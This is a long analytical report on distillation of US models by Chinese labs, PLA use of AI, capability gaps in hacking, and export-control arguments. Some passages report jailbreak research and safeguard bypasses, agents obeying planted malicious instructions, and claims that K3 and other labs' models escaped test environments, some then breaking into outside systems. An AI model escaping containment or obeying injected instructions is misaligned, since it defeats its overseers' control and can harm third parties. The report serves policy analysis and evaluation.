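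The broader claim that K3 learned from Claude in general is easier to believe. Anthropic counted 23 million exchanges by Moonshot between May and July and describes a system for turning Claude's reasoning into training data for Kimi models. Moonshot could have used answers from Opus in K3 over a longer period than answers from Fable.

Anastasios Angelopoulos, chief executive of Arena, which ranks models, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from the best American ones. K3 had just overtaken Fable 5 on one of Arena's coding leaderboards. That is evidence against pure imitation, but not against imitation followed by reinforcement learning. Nvidia used that combination to train a model that outperformed its much larger teacher at competitive programming. Arena's rankings also depend on users' preferences, and people have previously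 preferred answers that copied a stronger model's style.

In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers, so a laboratory no longer needs Claude or GPT for distillation. Signs that a model was distilled therefore don't identify its teacher. If an open-weight teacher had itself learned from Claude, some of Claude's habits would reach the new model without its developer sending Anthropic a request.

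Moonshot also has interests at stake and deserves the same scepticism as Anthropic. After K3's success, it told investors that it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months, according to a Bloomberg report cited in thezvi's *On Kimi K3*. A model built on Moonshot's own research is worth more to investors than a copy. *On Kimi K3* also observes that many commentators badly want Chinese open models to be catching up, some because they favour open models and others because they want OpenAI and Anthropic to fail.

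Moonshot most likely built a strong base model itself and used Claude's outputs, mostly from Opus, in later training. How much each contributed to K3's performance is unknown. Moonshot's training records could settle this. Comparing K3 before and after training on Claude's outputs would show what those outputs added.

### Core or one factor

The three agencies call distillation the core of Chinese AI development and "not merely a supplement", which is a stronger claim than any of this evidence supports. They infer it from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, which show that the companies badly wanted the data. But a company can spend heavily on data that adds only a little to its models.

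Other sources make smaller claims. Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese advances depend on American models "in significant part". According to Just Security, the Brookings Institution says distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories come close to American ones with much less computing power. The Straits Times quoted two people familiar with Chinese developers who described distillation as one factor among several.

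Copied answers are a small share of a large model's training data. At 5,000 tokens each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 755 billion tokens, less than 4 percent of the 20 trillion assumed earlier for pretraining a student. Copied answers could have more influence than their share suggests because they are concentrated in later training, when a model learns to reason and use tools. But the experiments on smaller students suggest that the base model largely determines what copied answers can add.

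Calling the copying "core" would be fair if Chinese models fell well behind once it stopped. Nobody has been able to observe that, because the laboratories switched to other accounts or other American models whenever a provider blocked them. If providers cut off most of the traffic, the next one or two generations of Chinese models will be the first test, although training on the outputs of strong open-weight models would reduce the effect of the cutoff.

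## What documents show about use by governments and armed forces

Anthropic and the US agencies accuse only companies of copying American models. The armed forces may still use those companies' models, and Chinese documents give fairly good evidence that the military wants them. The government could also have directed the copying, but the documents give hardly any evidence that it did.

Some definitions of adversarial distillation do not distinguish copying for a government from copying for a company. CNAS (2026), for example, includes copying for any entity under a foreign adversary's "jurisdiction or direction", which covers every company in China, even one that has never dealt with a ministry.

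### What the Chinese military asks for

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, publishes many of its purchasing requests. In *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to find the requests, had the model translate them, and then read many themselves.

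The 9,000 requests cover anything that might support AI, including drones and data storage, so only some concern language models. Many are for narrower tools, such as cameras that recognise faces at the gates of a base or software that detects submarines in sonar data, neither of which needs a frontier model. Others do call for language models, including one for a system to collect "cognitive domain information" from across the internet and analyse the people the PLA might try to influence.

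Most requests have small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. Probasco and colleagues say this suggests the PLA is experimenting. The notices show what the PLA wanted, but not whether a supplier delivered it, whether it worked or whether anyone uses it. The collection also leaves out classified purchases. The original notices have since gone offline and the study doesn't cite them individually, so outsiders can't easily check the study's interpretation.

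The collection includes requests for DeepSeek's models, but it ends in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1. McFaul and Bresnick describe later requests in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In March 2025, a military unit in Anhui province sought a practice environment for cyber operations that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". That August, another unit sought a DeepSeek system to translate documents and analyse flight paths. Other notices were for DeepSeek models to control groups of unmanned vehicles and to support propaganda. McFaul and Bresnick were arguing for limits on chip sales just before a congressional committee discussed such limits, but they quote the notices directly and acknowledge that the notices can't show how widely the PLA uses AI.

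Some of this work needs little hardware. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory requested sixteen H100s for research with "DeepSeek-70B" and a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, even the larger model would fit in the memory of a single H100. "DeepSeek-70B" is probably the version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, in which case an American company paid for the model's pretraining.

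### From requests to contracts

Contracts are better evidence of use than requests are. In an earlier study, CSET collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded to 1,560 organisations in 2023 and 2024. These figures don't show what share of requests led to contracts, because one purchase can produce several notices before anyone wins the contract.

Counts of procurement documents involving DeepSeek vary depending on who searched. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank that follows China, found dozens in six months of 2025 that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models, as reported in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. Reuters saw only a dozen tenders that year indicating use of DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Qwen, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

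Evidence that such systems work comes mostly from their developers. The Decoder's *Reuters*, an article on the same Reuters review, reports that researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system could analyse 10,000 combat scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for a traditional planning team. That speed doesn't show whether the analysis was good.

In October 2026, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank that wants to preserve the American lead in AI, published *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The paper combines AI companies' counts of copying with benchmark scores and documents on state use, including military use. It finds documented state use and research for DeepSeek and Qwen, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. The documented government uses mostly date from 2025 and 2026, after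 R1 had brought Chinese models close to American ones. The most likely reason is that officials adopted these models once they were good and free to download.

SCSP outlines a path from American models through resellers to Chinese companies' models and then to state systems, but cautions that it hasn't traced this path for every model. The best evidence of copying and the best evidence of military demand also concern different models. The detailed military requests for DeepSeek date from 2025, but most of the DeepSeek exchanges that Anthropic counted took place in July 2026, too late to have shaped the models in those requests. Alibaba sent Claude far more traffic than any other company, yet Reuters found its Qwen model in only one tender.

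A lack of tenders doesn't show that armed forces aren't using a company's models, though, because a unit can download free weights without buying anything. IAPS cites the PLA's purchases of DeepSeek models to connect its case for sanctions to national security. Those purchases show only that the PLA could benefit from whatever DeepSeek gained by copying.

### Encouragement is not direction

The Reuters investigation in The Straits Times is more useful for judging whether the government directed the copying. In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents and found that distillation from American models had spread from research into ordinary industry. In one project, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating AI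 agents, then used the plans to train a smaller model. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

The government documents encourage distillation in general. In January 2026, eight Chinese agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports training, fine-tuning and distilling models for industry. A factory could follow that advice by distilling a published Chinese model into a small one that inspects parts. According to Reuters, the documents contain no instruction to distil American models. A secret instruction wouldn't appear in public documents, so its absence is only limited evidence that none was given.

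NSA, CISA and FBI claimed only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the copying. Reuters reported that US Commerce Department officials complained about it to Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, which supports the claim for recent months. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

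One person familiar with the discussions also told Reuters that Chinese developers had asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins. Companies copying on the ministry's orders would have little need to ask, though they might still want its political protection.

### Military researchers who copied American models

No public evidence shows a government itself distilling a current frontier model, but a few Chinese military researchers have distilled older or smaller American models for limited tasks. NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI* carries a July 2026 Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation supplied many of them and published his own account in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026).

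The closest case involves PLA Unit 96941. Its researchers wanted software that could summarise sensitive military code, which they considered unsafe to give to an outside company's model. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of code, then used those summaries to train a domestic model intended to run entirely inside military networks. They reported no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision. Reuters describes the unit as working on intelligence and cyberwarfare, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the PLA's missile force, because that force's unit numbers begin with 96. On either account, a state body used distillation to copy one narrow skill from an American model released in 2022, and it published the result in 2025.

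| Researchers | Teacher | Purpose of the student |
|---|---|---|
| PLA Unit 96941 | GPT-3.5 | Summarising code |
| Xidian University, with a laboratory of the People's Armed Police | InstructGPT | Answering questions with step-by-step reasoning |
| North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry | Claude 3 Haiku | Classifying text, possibly for monitoring social media |
| PLA National University of Defense Technology | An image-processing model | Analysing video on board drones |
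| PLA Academy of Military Sciences | A target-recognition model | Recognising targets in simulated naval operations |

InstructGPT also dates from 2022, and Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model in Anthropic's early 2024 range. The drone and naval projects used distillation to shrink a vision model so it would run on small military hardware. The reports don't connect either project to an American frontier model.

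Newer work may exist. Cheung points out that Chinese journals take one to two years to publish, so these papers mostly describe experiments on models from 2023 and 2024, and a secret project might never appear in a journal. An intelligence service could also buy access through the same resellers that companies use, and a provider might not be able to tell the service from the companies.

Some of Cheung's other examples are weaker. He presents one paper as an attempt to hide copying, but its title describes using a backdoor to sabotage federated learning, in which several parties train a model together. Three of his notes are also out of order, so a passage about commands hidden in pictures of tanks cites a paper on watermarks. The GPT-3.5 case doesn't depend on these examples, and Reuters also reported it.

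Cheung also describes a survey in which researchers at the PLA's Army Engineering University review jailbreaks. They propose distilling the techniques that work into small, fast tools, which they say perform very well against commercial models with strong safety training. A state that could reliably get around a frontier model's refusals would have less need to build an equivalent without safeguards. But it would still depend on the provider, which could notice the requests and close the accounts.

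### Adapting a published model

Adapting an open-weight model avoids that dependence and is the cheapest route for most states. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, Reuters, 2024) describes an early case. Six researchers, some from institutes under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, turned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. They trained it on 100,000 military dialogues.

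If each dialogue had 500 tokens, that training would take

6 × (1.3 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10⁷) ≈ 3.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

or less than three hours' work for one H100 at 40 percent utilisation. Renting the chip would cost under $10. Even if the researchers repeated the training a hundred times, it would cost less than $1,000, so collecting suitable dialogues was probably the main expense.

ChatBIT's makers said it outperformed some models that were about 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, but they didn't say how they measured this or whether anyone had deployed it. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, doubted that so little data could have added much. The distillation experiments support her doubt, because a student's base model largely limits what later training can achieve.

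Adaptation mainly gives a state control over the model. The state can run it on a closed network, add secret documents and remove refusals, and the developer can neither see what the state does nor cut off its access. Meta's licence banned military use, but the company had few ways to enforce the ban once anyone could download the weights.

A state that starts from a published model also gets roughly that model's abilities, so it can get a more capable model whenever someone publishes a better one. In 2024 the PLA researchers used a small, outdated Llama model. By July 2026 they could have downloaded Kimi K3 and run it on a few dozen H100s. None of these documents shows whether the PLA has removed refusals from such a model.

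### Other governments

Some states use American companies' services. *Suspected Chinese government operatives used ChatGPT to shape mass surveillance proposals* (Lyngaas and Sciutto, 2025) reports OpenAI's finding that suspected Russian, North Korean and Chinese hackers used ChatGPT to refine their code or make phishing links more plausible. OpenAI said such groups were improving existing methods rather than inventing new kinds of attack. It also banned a user it linked to a Chinese government body, who had asked for help with a proposal to analyse the travel and police records of Uyghurs. China's embassy called such findings groundless.

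In these cases, OpenAI could read the requests, close the accounts and tell the press, a risk a state takes when it relies on someone else's service. The attributions are OpenAI's own, and it benefits from showing that its monitoring works. The cases also include only the users it caught.

The United Arab Emirates has trained its own models. The Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B in September 2023. The institute trained the 180-billion-parameter model on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the same formula. That is slightly more than DeepSeek used to pretrain V3 a year later, yet V3 was a much stronger model. A government can therefore pay for a large training run and still be well behind a company that uses a similar amount of computing power better.

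Abu Dhabi has also tried the cheaper route of building on an existing model. Its university for artificial intelligence built K2 Think, a reasoning model released in September 2025, on Alibaba's Qwen.

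## How capable and how well safeguarded released Chinese models are

Any well-equipped state can download and run the best Chinese open-weight models, so testing these models shows the minimum capability available to such a state. Most estimates put them four to eight months behind the best American models. They are further behind at hacking than on well-known tests of mathematics and science, and their safeguards did little to stop the testers.

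### The joint test of Kimi K3

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), government bodies that test AI models, jointly examined K3's hacking ability. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after K3's launch and before Moonshot released the weights. K3's hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests.

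One of these was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs websites' code in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. An early milestone is crashing the program, and the last is running any code the attacker chooses, which gives the attacker control of the target.

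K3 scored 32 percent, and GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, until then the best open-weight model at hacking, scored 24 percent. The leading US models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives the same figure and notes that the US models are unnamed. K3 didn't reach the last milestone on any of the 41 flaws, so its whole score comes from partial progress. The US models reached that milestone on 20 flaws on average. Partial progress could still be useful to a state whose own experts can complete the attack, but it isn't enough for an attacker who relies on the model alone.

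The other test simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, which AISI and CAISI estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best US models did so in six and seven.

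Even one success in ten attempts is useful to a state, because a state can keep trying. If K3's true success rate is one in ten, 22 attempts give a 90 percent chance of at least one complete attack (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one attempt of this length costs $46 with GLM-5.2. K3 is more expensive, but even at several times that price, 22 attempts would cost a few thousand dollars.

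Ten attempts are too few to measure K3's success rate well, though. The result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The simulated network also has no defenders, doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a route its designers put there for the attacker to find. In a real network, the first few failed attempts might alert the victim. AISI and CAISI conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone has given it access.

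The testers switched off the filters around the US models, so the scores measure the models' capability rather than the help a customer could get from them. K3's weights come without such filters, so for an outsider who wants help with an attack, K3's disadvantage against the US models is smaller than the gap in scores.

### How many months behind

AISI and CAISI have both given the gap in months for other Chinese models, but not for K3. Epoch AI also tracks the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

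| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on the simulated network | just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 on general ability | about 6 |
| CAISI (2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro on general ability | about 8 |

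Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. AISI measures the lag by finding a closed model with about the same score and counting the months between the two releases. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On the simulated network, it only matched the older Opus 4.5. A model can be good at single steps and still fail at a long attack, although AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. Through most of 2025, AISI's internal tests showed a lag of six to ten months.

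K3 got further through the network than GLM-5.2, and so further than Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. That puts K3 less than eight months behind on this test. In an earlier round of AISI tests, two models from April 2026 completed the same attack more often than K3, which succeeded once. GPT-5.5 succeeded three times in ten and a version of Mythos Preview six times. The difference between K3 and GPT-5.5 could easily be chance.

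CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro covers hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. CAISI assumes that each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

It then finds the values that best fit the results and converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. This 460-point difference multiplies the odds by roughly 13, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93 percent of tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

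DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the US frontier, rather than eight. Both figures can be accurate because the gap depends heavily on the test.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97 | 100 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 90 | 96 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 74 | 81 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44 | 78 |
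| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | 46 | 79 |
| Hacking exercises (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32 | 71 |

DeepSeek's report doesn't include the last three tests. CAISI keeps PortBench private, and outsiders have had little access to the set of abstract puzzles, so developers could hardly have trained for either. Some gaps near the top of the table are small because scores can't go above 100. That limit doesn't explain the difference between the two software engineering tests, since neither model is close to the maximum on either. The gap is 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and 34 on PortBench.

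GLM-5.2 shows a similar pattern. Z.ai placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, and its political superiors have used its results. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation proved that "American AI dominates". For V4 Pro, however, CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores. AISI also found that V4 Pro lagged, by five months on short hacking tasks and by more than seven on the simulated network.

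The estimated lag also depends on how analysts convert a score gap into months. Epoch AI reports that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of 8 index points, or four months, since January 2026. But its trend data show that the best score has risen by only 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate gaining 8 points takes about seven months. The four-month figure measures how long ago a closed model had the open model's score, while the seven-month figure measures how long it would take to gain 8 points at the average rate of progress. The two differ most after a sudden jump at the frontier, such as the one AISI saw in hacking with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The four-month figure may be too pessimistic for defenders who want to know how long they have before an open model matches today's best.

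Opinions on the gap varied even more after K3's launch. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, put it at "a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Lambert estimated three to five months in his newsletter, Interconnects. thezvi estimated at least four months and probably six, and noted that K3's unofficial score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. K3 was therefore a large advance, but about as large as earlier Chinese releases had led people to expect.

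A lag is also shortest on the day a follower releases a model. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a mix of tests, placed K3 third in July and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). K3 fell in the ranking because American companies had released better models.

### Results since October

In early October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence announced that the gap between US and Chinese models on one test, LiveBench, had shrunk to a record low of 3 percent. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model 83.4, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese. A percentage gap in test scores can't be converted into a lead in months, and it is weak evidence of how the models compare on tasks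 that LiveBench leaves out.

By late November, however, another ranking showed Chinese models further behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's new K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. It also cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. A recent change to Artificial Analysis's tests slightly lowered Chinese models' positions, which explains part of their drop since the summer.

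Tom's Hardware expects the gap to reach nine months as Chinese laboratories lose access to rented chips and American companies make copying harder. K3.1 Pro's low score isn't evidence for this forecast, because Moonshot announced the model in October, before the US rule on rented chips took effect in November. A better early sign is a Reuters report, which Tom's Hardware repeats, that Z.ai has postponed releases because it has fewer advanced chips to use.

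### Whether copying explains the weakness at hacking

K3 came close to Fable 5 on several general tests but scored less than half as high as the leading US models on ExploitBench. The Decoder suggests that distillation explains the low score, because Anthropic's filters would have kept most answers about writing exploits out of any material Moonshot collected from Claude.

This could well have happened, since Z.ai reportedly gave up on copying Fable 5 because of its cyber safeguards. But The Decoder also argues that the joint test supports its explanation, because the US models showed their full skill only with the filters off. Those models would have scored the same however Moonshot had trained K3, so the result isn't evidence for one explanation over another.

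Moonshot's models were also weak at hacking before Fable 5 existed. In November 2025, seven months before Anthropic introduced Fable 5 and its classifiers, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 40.0 percent on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, against GPT-5's 73.5, although it slightly outscored GPT-5 on one mathematics contest, 93.1 percent to 91.8. Moonshot also reportedly forwarded requests mostly to Opus models, whose cyber safeguards may have been weaker than Fable 5's, so it could probably have collected more cyber material from Claude than The Decoder assumes.

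Training aimed at benchmarks would produce similar scores. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, companies in the industry routinely buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. A model trained this way does well on famous tests and worse on unfamiliar ones. V4 Pro fits that pattern, since it was far behind on abstract puzzles and rewriting programs even though no cyber filter would have kept DeepSeek from collecting answers on either. It is harder to say whether K3 fits, because AISI and CAISI tested it only on hacking.

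A shortage of chips could also be responsible. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, told the World Economic Forum that her company "didn’t have the luxury to simply scale up compute". Models practise tasks like long attacks through reinforcement learning, which uses a lot of computing power. Qian cites an estimate that post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, will take 55 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power by late 2026, up from about 5 percent in early 2024. A laboratory with fewer chips can't match that much practice. However, thezvi judges that K3 is closer to the frontier in post-training than in pretraining, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a chip shortage were the cause.

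The most informative case is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released to selected partners in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai built it on the same base as GLM-5.2 and attributes the whole improvement to later training, according to KrASIA. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent in about two months. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent and Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent.

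These figures come from Z.ai, and they also show where GLM-5.3 still trails Mythos 5. Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent on ExploitBench. In a timed test of developing attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in the first two hours and 25 in the next four, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and then 66.

If the ExploitBench figures are roughly right, GLM-5.2 was weak at writing exploits because it had too little training in that skill, and the same is probably true of K3. Copying may have helped GLM-5.3 improve, since Anthropic says Z.ai trained it partly on another American model's solutions to hacking exercises. Nobody has separated the effect of those solutions from the effect of practice.

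Moonshot removed cyber-related material from K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Removing the material therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, so much of its hacking ability must come from general programming skill. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified the results.

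Z.ai's older GLM 5.1, which Z.ai is said to have distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, did better overall than Opus 4.6 on ten hacking exercises run by Dualuse. The exercises were based on flaws that Dualuse's own researchers had found, including one that allowed account takeovers at a large American bank. Ten unreviewed exercises are thin evidence, but they count against treating weakness at hacking as a sign that a model is a distilled copy.

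Anthropic's filters may have contributed to K3's low score, but the public evidence isn't enough to separate their effect from that of Moonshot's training choices or chip supply. Z.ai apparently fixed the same weakness in about two months without a new base model, which matters more to a government that holds K3's weights.

### What the models refuse

K3 attempted exploits and network attacks when testers asked, and AISI and CAISI report that its safeguards did not prevent either. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused short hacking tasks, mostly those that involved reverse-engineering software, but the refusals hardly slowed AISI down.

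The US models in the joint test also attempted the attacks and fully exploited about half of the flaws. Their filters were off, and any refusals still trained into them did not stop them. For hacking, much of an American product's safety advantage over K3 therefore comes from the filters and customer checks around it.

The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* reports a claim by Frontier Security, an American security firm, that K3 escaped a closed test environment developed by AISI but didn't go on to attack anyone. The firm's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said that K3's lack of guardrails makes it "a very good hacking model", though the joint test suggests that "very good" is too strong. Such escapes aren't specific to Chinese models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have reported that their models escaped tests too, and some went on to break into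 other organisations' systems.

The largest measured difference in safeguards is from 2025, when CAISI tested R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for US models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as agents built on US models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. The model dates from May 2025, so these figures don't describe what Chinese laboratories release now.

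Moonshot has since trained its models to refuse harmful requests more often. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (November 2026), Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine reported for the research organisation FAR.AI that K3.1 Pro complied with only 0.3 percent of direct harmful requests, but that its safeguards failed under attack.

Safeguards also vary a good deal between American developers. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI had four American models attacked under identical conditions and found that the cost of reliably breaking their safeguards differed more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

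Chinese laboratories have put more effort into political restrictions. When CAISI asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in Chinese about sensitive subjects, the model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7 percent in English. Moonshot could evidently shape the model's answers on the subjects Chinese regulators check most closely.

Two recent decisions suggest that some of these companies now take the risk of hacking more seriously. Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights while it did safety work and gave access only to chosen security partners (Abdullahi, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Moonshot removed cyber material from K3.1 Pro's training, which has a more lasting effect because Z.ai's limits end once the weights are public. But a government with its own hacking exercises could train K3.1 Pro on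 them, much as Z.ai trained GLM-5.3.

### What outsiders cannot test

Released models show only the minimum that Chinese laboratories can do. Moonshot's comparison shows that it has a version of K3.1 Pro that is better at hacking than the one it offers the public. Between August and the release of the weights, Z.ai had a model that most outside researchers couldn't examine. Alibaba offers its larger Qwen 4 model only through an API, according to Tom's Hardware. American companies also keep models to themselves, so nobody can use public tests to calculate the gap between the two countries' best unreleased models.

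A secret state hacking model is much more plausible than a secret general-purpose model far ahead of K3.1 Pro. The general-purpose model would need a large pretraining run, and China's leading laboratories are already short of the chips for that. A military unit could build the hacking model by downloading K3 and training it for a few months on software flaws its own staff have found, and could run it on a few dozen chips. Nothing in the public record shows that a unit has done this, but one that had would have no reason to publish the model's test scores.

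## Does restriction matter if a rival could build the model anyway?

Some people conclude that if a state can make its own hacking model without safeguards, the United States gains nothing by withholding its models or its chips. In Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*, from May 2026, Huang says that China doesn't need American chips and that Huawei is "flourishing in our absence". Nvidia makes its money by selling those chips. *The crypto wars are back*, a post from the software security company Corgea, compares controls on models with American controls on encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed because the mathematics was public and any determined adversary could build or buy strong encryption.

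The comparison with encryption software fits models with published weights better than others, because anyone can copy the weights. It is weaker for models with unpublished weights. A programmer could write encryption software from a published description, but training a frontier model from a description takes a huge number of chips.

### The argument from inevitability

The full argument needs five premises:

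1. A capable state will get an equivalent of any model it can't use.
2. It will leave out the safeguards if it wants to.
3. It makes no important difference if the state gets the equivalent later or can run fewer copies of it.
4. The restriction does nothing useful against anyone else.
5. The restriction costs the side that imposes it sales, talent or tools for its own defenders.

If all five premises are true, restriction hurts only the side that imposes it. People usually argue for premises 1, 2 and 5 and leave 3 and 4 unstated. The evidence supports premise 2, since whoever does the later training decides what a model refuses. It also supports premise 1 for China, with a lag of some months. Most objections are therefore to premises 3 and 4.

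| Objection | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|
| Defenders can use the delay to fix what the model would exploit | 3 |
| Running many copies takes many chips | 3 |
| Most states can't build an equivalent | 1 |
| Safeguards still stop criminals and small groups | 4 |
| A state that publishes its equivalent arms everyone, so delaying that state delays everyone | 4 |

### What defenders can do with a delay

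In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts that nobody can deny a dangerous capability to others forever. The computing power needed to reproduce it falls too fast, often from a world-class cluster to a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. But the capability becomes widely available only some time after the first frontier model has it, and she wants society to use this "adaptation buffer" to prepare. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had earlier urged governments to reduce the harm from AI that has already spread, as well as to limit its spread.

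*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, uses an economic model to reach a similar conclusion. Controls that make a capability more expensive to acquire delay its spread for a limited time, which governments should use to control the other things an attacker needs. For a biological weapon, that could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, one of Toner's examples, while for hacking it mostly means fixing software flaws.

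At least one defender has used such a period well. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws before the model's public release, about ten times as many as it found with Claude Opus 4.6. But Mozilla has skilled engineers and controls its own code. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) points out that hospitals, utilities and port authorities often lack the staff to turn access to a model into better security. They also have to test each patch, because a bad one can bring down the systems it was meant to protect, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did at many airports in 2024.

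Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools those defenders can use, and send engineers to install them. One US programme is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospitals' computer systems. Without such work, they argue, most defenders will be no better prepared when the delay ends.

### A worked example

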